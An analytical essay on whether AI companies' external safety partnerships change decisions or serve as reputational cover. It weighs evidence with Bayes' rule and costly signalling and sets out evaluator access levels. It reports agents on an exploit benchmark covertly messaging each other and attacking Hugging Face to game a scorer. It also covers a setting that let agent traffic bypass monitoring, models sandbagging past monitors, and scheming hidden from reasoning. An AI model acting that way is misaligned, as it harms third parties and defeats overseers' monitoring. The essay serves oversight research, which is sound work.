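# Telling genuine safety partnerships from reputational cover at AI companies

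## What outside safety partners do, and what is in dispute

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, bring in outsiders to examine their safety work. Some of these outsiders test a new model for dangerous abilities before its public release. Others check the company's own tests or try to break its safeguards. An *external safety partner* is any outside nonprofit, government institute or business that tests, reviews or advises on this work. An *external evaluator* is a partner whose job is to test models or review safety practices and report the results. The companies cite these partnerships as evidence that they take the risks of AI seriously. Some critics suspect that a number of the partnerships do more for the companies' image than for safety.

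### How a model reaches the public

A company makes a model by training a neural network on a very large body of data, often for months, and saving copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Further training then shapes how the model answers people. The company tests late checkpoints for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. Then it decides whether to release the model. If it does, it also publishes a *system card*, which describes the testing, the risks and the safeguards.

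Outsiders have mostly become involved late in this process. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts their contributions into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. The evaluations of GPT-5 included tests for offensive hacking and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a methodology review, outsiders criticise the company's own experiments. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because the experiments needed computing infrastructure that few outside the big companies have. In the third form, subject-matter experts probe the model. Biologists, for example, worked through their own scenarios with a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice.

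A company can also use its own model in its own work, often before public release. This *internal deployment* now includes parts of AI research itself. Some internal models are never sold, so tests scheduled around a launch date may never cover them.

### Who the partners are

The best-known evaluators are small research organisations, most of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) appears most often in the events below. One of its standard measurements is the "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task a model can complete by itself, measured by how long the task takes a human. Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and has published a report on OpenAI's o1 model. SecureBio focuses on biological risks and created the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI used as outside evidence on GPT-5. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave.

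OpenAI's 2025 account mentions work with two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The press now calls the American body CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. A government institute does not need the company's money, but it answers to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI's staff recently began reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre may still influence companies in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

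Commercial firms are the newest large group. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also conceded in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a much smaller firm that studies the internal workings of neural networks, as one of its outside assessors.

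### From GPT-4 to the White House accord

OpenAI dates its practice of giving outsiders early checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. In most outside testing at AI companies over the next three years or so, evaluators sent inputs to a checkpoint through an API, an interface that lets one program query another over a network, and studied the outputs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises this approach. Evaluators can learn a good deal this way about what a model is able to do, but not whether the company's staff read the alerts from their own monitoring system, or what permissions the model has when it works inside the company.

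In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first *embedded assessment* of an AI developer's internal systems, meaning an evaluation by outsiders who work inside the company with access to its systems, documents and staff. METR also continued older kinds of work, listing a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report in May and a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June.

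In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve because of an error in the benchmark. They were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

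Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports far more attacking agents than the one or two in earlier accounts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal-only research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The usual pre-launch testing would not have covered that model, however good the testers were.

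Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August to study what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues also record general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

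On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, identify as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its voluntary steps include an "independent external auditor" to assess whether a company's internal controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The first deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, require each company to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

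### The disagreement

People disagree about how much the present arrangements for outside testing are worth, though hardly anyone in this debate argues that companies should test their models alone. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies they would police. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and it says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Others in the field point out that the field has always been small and that former company employees are often the people best able to judge a model.

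Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, had a different complaint, telling Curi that he welcomed what the companies were doing but objected that it rested only on their goodwill. That was largely true of the arrangements under discussion in September 2026, though laws and regulatory codes have begun to call for outside checks. Charnock and colleagues point to an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to using independent external evaluators.

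Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the science of AI evaluation and the field's independence. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, a company can give evaluators access without their learning much of use. Companies can also give less access than they promised. When OpenAI presented its first embedded assessors in November, safety researchers said the terms fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

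### Genuine partnership and reputational cover

These complaints assume that a partnership is meant to change what the company does. A partner's *counterfactual influence* is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the partner. A partnership is *genuine* to the extent that it has this influence on decisions that affect safety. It is *reputational cover* when its main effect is to make the company look safer and it has little or no effect on the company's decisions.

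Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June with a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and in May an outside evaluator reports that simple rewording gets past the filter. If the company delays the release by two weeks and repairs the filter, the evaluator's influence is the delay and the repair. That influence is close to zero if the company's own testers would have caught the fault in time anyway. If the company instead releases the model on 1 June with the old filter and mentions the finding deep in the system card, readers of the card learn about the fault, but the evaluator has not changed the release.

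An evaluator who examines a sound model and reports no problem will change nothing on that occasion, so one uneventful test doesn't prove that a partnership is cover. The important question is whether the company would have acted on a bad result. A partner can also influence a company before finding anything. Engineers who know that outsiders will inspect their monitoring system in March may well fix it in February, and the partner deserves credit for that even if it then reports nothing notable.

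Whether a partnership is cover does not depend on motive. A company's safety staff may sincerely want outside criticism, but if its executives go on deciding as they would have anyway, the partnership is still cover. Genuine partnership and cover are the ends of a scale, and a single partnership can serve both purposes at once. OpenAI, in its 2025 account, gives both as reasons for outside testing, saying that it informs deployment decisions and fosters trust. Seeking trust is fine if the testing does inform those decisions, because a company that has submitted to real scrutiny has earned some credit for it.

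The harder case is an evaluator who does honest work and unknowingly serves as cover. An outside team may test one risk carefully while the company's publicity leaves the impression that someone has checked the whole model, or it may never learn what executives did with its findings. The Hugging Face investigation shows how easily readers could be misled even when evaluators are candid. OpenAI's report mentions the work of METR and Redwood, which readers could mistake for an endorsement. METR stated that it had not seen the report before publication and that confirming the report's claims was outside the scope of the investigation. It also disclosed that wanting to keep good working relations with companies, and not to deter them from inviting outsiders in future, had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The investigation also shows signs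 of a working partnership. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to supply fuller records after the evaluators had noted gaps.

Critics call the bad end of the scale *safety-washing*, which means presenting work or products as safer, or more concerned with safety, than they are. The word is modeled on *greenwashing*, the same practice with environmental claims. The stock example of greenwashing is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment and keeps the savings on laundry. *Beware safety-washing*, a post written for the Effective Altruism Forum and in circulation by February 2023, draws this parallel and acknowledges an earlier LessWrong post with almost the same title. One of its examples is a company that sets up a safety team, promotes it to the press and gives it little power. Safety-washing involves misleading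 people, but a company can gain reputational cover even if everything it publishes is accurate.

That post proposes outside validation as one remedy, modeled on the labels that certify humane treatment of farm animals, and warns that companies might learn to game it. External evaluators now provide that validation, so the warning applies to them. Knowing how much a partner changed a release would settle any given case, but nobody can observe the release that would have happened without the partner. Outsiders have to look for evidence that separates a genuine partnership from cover in contracts, dates, published reports and changes of plan.

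## How to weigh a piece of evidence

Evidence supports the view that a partnership is genuine only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the partnership is genuine than if it is reputational cover. The announcement of a new evaluator is very weak evidence, because companies that want outside criticism and companies that only want to look as if they do will both announce one.

Intelligence analysts use the same rule. Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), a procedure written for the CIA, illustrates it with a fever. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Heuer calls evidence *diagnostic* when it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. He warns that analysts tend to pick the explanation that looks right and then collect facts that fit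 it, without noticing that most of those facts fit the other explanations too. This mistake is easy to make with AI companies, because an admirer can cite a company's partnerships, pledges and system cards as proof of good faith, and a cynic can cite the same list as public relations.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds. Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. The rule is then a single multiplication:

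odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the partnership is genuine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the partnership is cover. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x / (x + 1).

Partnerships fall on a scale from genuine to cover, but the arithmetic requires two separate hypotheses. In the examples here, a partnership is "genuine" if a bad finding would change what the company does, and "cover" if it would not.

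A reader who has no idea whether a partnership is genuine or cover starts from even odds. The company then issues a press release praising its new evaluator. If 90% of companies in genuine partnerships would do this, and 80% of companies seeking cover would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 1, so the press release raises the probability that the partnership is genuine only from 50% to about 53%.

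Suppose instead that the company says its model poses little risk, and the evaluator publishes a report saying the evidence doesn't support this. Many genuine partners will have nothing to disagree about, so let the probability of a published disagreement be 0.6 if the partnership is genuine. A company seeking cover would try to choose an agreeable partner or keep control of the report, so let the probability be 0.1 if the partnership is cover. The ratio is 6, and a reader who starts at 50% that the partnership is genuine moves to about 86%.

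### How far the answer depends on the inputs

All four of those probabilities are assumptions, because nobody has a collection of partnerships, already sorted into genuine and cover, in which to count press releases and disagreements. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give guidelines for applying Bayes' rule to the documents and testimony that social scientists use to reconstruct events. They concede that researchers can't specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they still think writing them down is useful because it shows exactly where two people disagree.

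Both examples are debatable. A partnership makes poor cover if nobody hears about it, so perhaps 95% of companies seeking cover would issue a press release. In that case, the press release counts very slightly against the company.

The 0.1 probability of a published disagreement under cover may also be too low, because honest evaluators who unknowingly serve as cover will still publish disagreements. If half of cover partnerships involve such evaluators, who publish a disagreement half the time, and the rest involve compliant evaluators, who do so a tenth of the time, the overall probability under cover is 0.3. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 2. A published disagreement is therefore good evidence that the evaluator is independent, but weaker evidence that anyone at the company listens.

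The table shows how these choices, and the reader's starting point, affect the result.

| Evidence | Probability if genuine | Probability if cover | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| Press release, if cover needs publicity | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| Published disagreement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
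| Published disagreement, if many ignored evaluators are honest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| No published disagreement | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 10% | 31% | 64% |

The press release barely matters under any of these assumptions. The disagreement always helps the company's case, but by very different amounts, and a reader who started as a sceptic may reasonably remain one. The last row subtracts each of the original figures for disagreement from 1. Anyone who counts a disagreement in a company's favour has to count its absence against the company, at least a little.

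Heuer recommends finding the few items a conclusion depends on and asking what would follow if one of them were wrong or faked. Here the conclusion depends almost entirely on the published disagreement. A reader should therefore check whether it concerned something important or only a detail the company could comfortably tolerate a dispute about.

### Clauses of one contract

We can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence together only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the partnership is genuine, seeing one piece doesn't make another more or less likely.

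Suppose a contract lets the evaluator interview staff, publish its results and receive notice before the company ends the arrangement, and a reader judges each clause twice as likely in a genuine partnership as in cover. If the clauses appear independently of one another in both cases, their combined ratio is 8, which raises a probability of 50% to 89%. But if the company's lawyers copied all three clauses from one template, the second and third are nearly certain in either case once the reader has seen the first. If each of those two has a probability of 0.95 in a genuine partnership and 0.9 in cover, given the clauses already read, the combined ratio is only about 2.2. The probability is then about 69%, two percentage points more than the first clause justified by itself.

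A version of this mistake came up in the English trial of Sally Clark, who was convicted of murdering her two baby sons. A medical expert squared the frequency of sudden infant death in families like hers and put the chance of two such deaths at 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called this approach statistically invalid in general. Squaring assumes that the deaths are independent, but the Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* explained that shared genes or surroundings may make a second death in the same family much more likely. The mathematics magazine Plus used a figure of 1 in 1,303 for a first death and a rough 1 in 100 for a second, which gives 1 in 130,000 for both. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would have made two deaths look thirteen times rarer. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

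The clauses of a contract come from a common source, and so do a press release, a blog post and a chief executive's speech about the same partnership. A reader usually learns more from evidence with a different origin, such as a former employee's account or a change in a release date, than from another clause.

### Signals that cost something

Some actions have a high likelihood ratio because a company seeking cover would find them too expensive. The economist Michael Spence explained when this happens in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using hiring as an example. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. Spence argued that education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones need less money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone will make the same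 choice, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

In Spence's example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to an employer and each worker in another is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who reaches it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than taking the wage of 1 with no education. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. So only the more productive workers get the education, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 both groups get the education, and above 2 neither does.

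An AI company could signal that a safety partnership is genuine by letting the evaluator publish without the company's approval. A company that acts on bad findings risks some embarrassment, but one that ignores them risks much more, because each report may describe a fault it left in place. A press release is weaker evidence because either company could issue one with almost no expense or risk.

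*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. The report, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the four kinds of cost that the political scientist Kai Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek sorts costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and whether they depend on what the sender goes on to do.

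A *tied hands* signal is a promise that hurts the sender only if it later breaks its word. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. A company that has promised outside testing before every release will face awkward questions if it releases a model without that testing.

*Sunk costs* are costs that a sender pays up front and can't recover, whatever it does afterwards. CSET's example is large investments in AI testing facilities.

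*Installment costs* are also unavoidable, but the sender pays them in the future. CSET's examples include continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for how data centres use their chips. A company also takes on an installment cost when it commits years of staff time to answering an evaluator's requests.

*Reducible costs* are costs that a sender pays now and can offset through later conduct. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand more easily. This investment makes inspecting the models easier, so a company that later inspects them closely offsets more of the cost than a company that never does.

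Quek tested how the four kinds of cost affect onlookers in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that a country had threatened war over territory, and that sending the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. These results show what persuades people, but an expensive gesture may persuade them even if a company seeking cover would have made it too. A reader still has to ask how likely such a company would be to make the gesture.

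### GPT-4 and Claude

A case study in *Decoding Intentions* compares two companies' signals. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found that researchers interested in the model's risks received the card well, but it did less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They blamed OpenAI's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model that its customers already used widely. ChatGPT's success alarmed other technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster.

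Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The paper "Decoding Intentions" classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and credited the company with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

The comparison is useful but uneven, because it weighs OpenAI's document against the company's wider conduct but credits Anthropic for a single decision. A delay can also have ordinary commercial causes, such as an unfinished product, and outsiders can only estimate the revenue a company gave up. Still, a delay that costs sales is harder to fake than a long document. The ChatGPT episode also supports a warning repeated in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that not all signals are intentional. OpenAI did not plan the launch as a message about safety, yet the launch affected its reputation more than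 the system card it wrote for that purpose.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive, rebuked Toner in an email, writing that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism's summary of a New York Times account. Altman then tried to get Toner off the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which also cites the Times. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, relaying a New Yorker article, adds an unnamed source's allegation that Altman falsely told some directors that others supported Toner's removal. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

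In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned less than five days later, after staff threatened to leave, and Toner resigned from the board. The paper was only part of the dispute. In an interview the following May, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

The rebuke is some evidence that OpenAI wanted only flattering scrutiny, but it may be weak evidence. A company seeking cover would probably react badly when one of its directors praised a rival in print. But a company that welcomed criticism in private might react badly too, if a regulator was investigating it and the criticism came from someone who helped govern it. The likelihood ratio is therefore below 1, though perhaps not far below. The rebuke is also only indirect evidence about how OpenAI treats its partners, because Toner was a director and not an external evaluator.

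### What a signal costs a rich company

A sum that would ruin a small firm may be a minor expense for a leading AI company. The billions that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest will pay for a lot of testing, but the amount alone can't show whether Anthropic will act on the results. In Spence's model, a signal works because it costs one kind of sender more than the other, and a rich company can afford to spend heavily whether it wants safety or only a reputation for it.

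The problem gets worse as the rewards for looking safe increase. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rival countries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk and installment costs would work poorly, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, so it would accept the same costs and wait. The same reasoning applies to companies, though they have less at stake. If looking safe brings in customers and keeps regulators away, a company with weak safeguards may have the strongest reason to spend money on looking safe.

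A company may also give up little by restricting its own business. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave the model only to selected partners, because it had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that some sceptics suspected Anthropic limited the release because it couldn't have handled the demand. Anthropic said it had acted purely for safety.

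The suspicion matters even if Anthropic was sincere. Suppose a company with plenty of computing power would hold back such a model with probability 0.5 if it put safety first, and 0.1 if it cared only about its image. The ratio of those probabilities is 5, so holding back raises the chance that the company puts safety first from 50% to 83%. A company that is short of computing power gives up few sales by waiting, so the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.5. The ratio is then 1.4, and the chance rises only to 58%. An outsider who doesn't know how much computing power the company had should choose a figure between 58% and 83%.

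So the objection is right about spending, but it has less force against penalties that depend on conduct. The right to publish is one example, because money doesn't remove the embarrassment of a damaging report. Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which a state hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. An AI company could similarly deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if the company refused an evaluator the agreed access. The sum would have to exceed what the company could gain by refusing, and Patell and Guest doubt that states could always meet the equivalent condition. They add that a sender's intentions can change after it sends a signal, especially as it grows more powerful.

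### When the partner has nothing to change

An evaluation that leads to no visible changes doesn't prove that a partnership is reputational cover, since a careful company may have fixed its faults beforehand. The company may also make changes privately, such as repairing a security flaw it doesn't want to publicize.

Suppose outsiders see no change after 70% of evaluations in genuine partnerships and 95% of those in cover partnerships. Seeing no change then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, which lowers the probability that a partnership is genuine from 50% to 42%. This is a small shift, though critics often treat the lack of visible change as decisive. The company's explanation that the evaluators "found nothing that needed fixing" is also weak evidence, because a company would report this after either a thorough test of a sound model or a shallow test of a dangerous one.

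Heuer suggests asking why expected evidence is missing. It may not exist or may be hard to observe, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. Heuer also warns against ruling out deception just because no sign of it has appeared, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs. The warning is sound, but a reader still can't count the lack of signs as evidence *for* deception, because an honest company leaves none either.

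When outsiders know that the evaluator reported a serious fault before release, a genuine partnership should usually lead to some visible response, such as a delay, a repair or a public explanation of why the company went ahead. If the probability of no visible response is 0.2 for a genuine partnership and 0.8 for cover, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and seeing no response lowers a 50% probability that the partnership is genuine to 20%. A visible response is not conclusive, since the company may have already planned the repair, and showing that the partner caused a decision requires separate tests. When the evaluator reports no fault, the weight of that result depends on whether it could have found one with the models, records and staff it had access to.

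## Checking what the partner was allowed to examine

An evaluator can find faults only in what it examines. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's system for monitoring its internal agents has a serious gap. An evaluator who tests only the public chatbot might have a 5% chance of noticing the gap, so a clean report lowers the reader's estimate only to 29%. An evaluator who spends weeks attacking the monitoring system itself might have an 80% chance, so a clean report lowers the estimate to 8%.

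What an evaluator can find depends on the *access terms*, the agreed rules on which models, records, systems and staff the partner may examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A company can therefore call very different arrangements "independent testing".

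### What each kind of access can support

The least access a partner can have is to the public product, which anyone can test. Such tests support claims about what users can get from the product today, for example that it refuses a given list of dangerous requests. The tester often can't tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused, and learns nothing about the next version or about models the company keeps for itself.

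With an unreleased checkpoint, the evaluator can make similar claims before the public gets the model. Those claims apply to the released model only if the company doesn't change the checkpoint after testing, so a careful report identifies the version tested. Access to several checkpoints from one training run is better, because it lets the evaluator see how behavior changes during training. Charnock and colleagues, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also warn that signs of scheming can appear during training and later vanish because the model has learned to keep them out of its written reasoning. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint would miss those signs.

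Testing a version without safeguards supports a different claim, that the model could not do much harm even if its safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for setting an upper limit on a system's risks. If a guarded model refuses to help an evaluator with a weapon, the evaluator learns that the safeguards withstood those particular attempts, but not whether the model could have helped. Tests of the unguarded version, however, can't show that the safeguards work. A company that claims its model has both little dangerous ability and strong safeguards needs an evaluator who has tested both versions.

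Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Evaluators who can read the raw text, not just a summary, can sometimes see that a model is failing a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading this text, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Charnock and colleagues report a METR result in which monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could see the reasoning, and 52% when they couldn't.

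Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning, though, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. OpenAI found that its Astra model could sandbag when told to without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging. At Anthropic, a configuration error let the contents of a model's reasoning affect its reward in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. An evaluator who relies on raw reasoning should also ask how the company trained that reasoning.

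The next step is access to the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while working). Apollo Research (2026) explains that a model that is capable of deception and can tell a test from real use might behave well in every test and differently after release. With access to the activations, researchers can look for a pattern that indicates the model has recognised a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that its good behaviour will last beyond the test. But nobody can yet read a model's aims directly from its weights, and the weights contain no information about what the company lets the model do.

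Training data and records help evaluators check claims about causes, such as whether training rewarded cheating or included the questions from a test the model later passed. Evaluators don't need to see everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the environments, or practice tasks, in which a model learns by trial and error. A sample chosen by the company is much less useful, and even a random sample from the records of one training run can't reveal a second run the company never mentioned.

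Evaluators need access to the live internal systems to check claims about how a company controls its own models. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but that figure applied to one category and did not show how well others were covered. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone with access to the live system could have sent test traffic through it and checked what the monitors picked up. METR did this at Anthropic and found that changing a single setting made agent traffic bypass the monitoring. Such findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their tools and permissions.

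Finally, an evaluator may be able to talk freely with staff, choosing whom to ask and following up without a manager in the room. Staff can say whether anyone reads the alerts, which written procedures people skip, and who overruled whom before a launch. Their accounts can't prove that a filter works, and staff may keep quiet about embarrassing matters or move sensitive discussions where the evaluator won't see them.

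Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access inside a company into three groups: infrastructure, personnel and documentation. They expect most assessments to need all three, because each can expose errors in the others. Suppose a policy requires someone to review every alert within a day. The log may show that reviewers closed all of last month's alerts on time, but an engineer may explain that a new filter discards most alerts before they enter the log. An evaluator with only the documents would have concluded that the company follows its policy.

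Their standard for sufficient access is *parity*. The evaluator should be able to see what the company's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments or, for some questions, what a senior alignment researcher sees. The company should grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Parity is useful because a reader can ask of any refusal whether an employee doing the same job could have opened the file. But it sets no minimum level of access. If the company's own risk team can't see something important, an evaluator with full parity can't see it either.

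### How much confidence the access justifies

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that tie confidence in an audit to the auditor's access. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust from the company.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, raw reasoning, filters switched off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled coaxing, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
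| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, full safety documents, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment, problems outside the samples |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
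| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The levels are most useful for catching exaggeration. At level 1, an auditor might test a system through an API for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. If the company then writes in a press release that "independent experts confirmed that our model is safe", it is claiming much more than the audit can support. A level 1 audit provides little evidence about the company's other models or its internal use of AI, and its conclusions depend on the company having told the auditor the truth.

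In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for a company with billions in revenue to stop at level 1, although staff time and the shortage of qualified auditors are real constraints. Several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in recommending more of them. But the reasoning about what each kind of access can reveal doesn't depend on that interest, and readers can check it themselves.

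Some partnerships don't fit a single row, because an evaluator may see a great deal of one system and nothing of the others. A reader should therefore apply the levels separately to each claim the company makes.

### Transluce's pilot at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, is unusually open about the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff are to examine OpenAI's internal tests for whether its models deceive people, manipulate them or cheat to get rewards. The project therefore mainly assesses OpenAI's tests, and only indirectly its models.

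Transluce gets access to "a handful" of OpenAI's models, including their raw chains of thought. At least one of the models is for internal use only, which is an improvement on testing tied to product launches. But Transluce's announcement doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether they include OpenAI's most capable one. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so access to them may help OpenAI and its board, but the public won't learn what Transluce finds.

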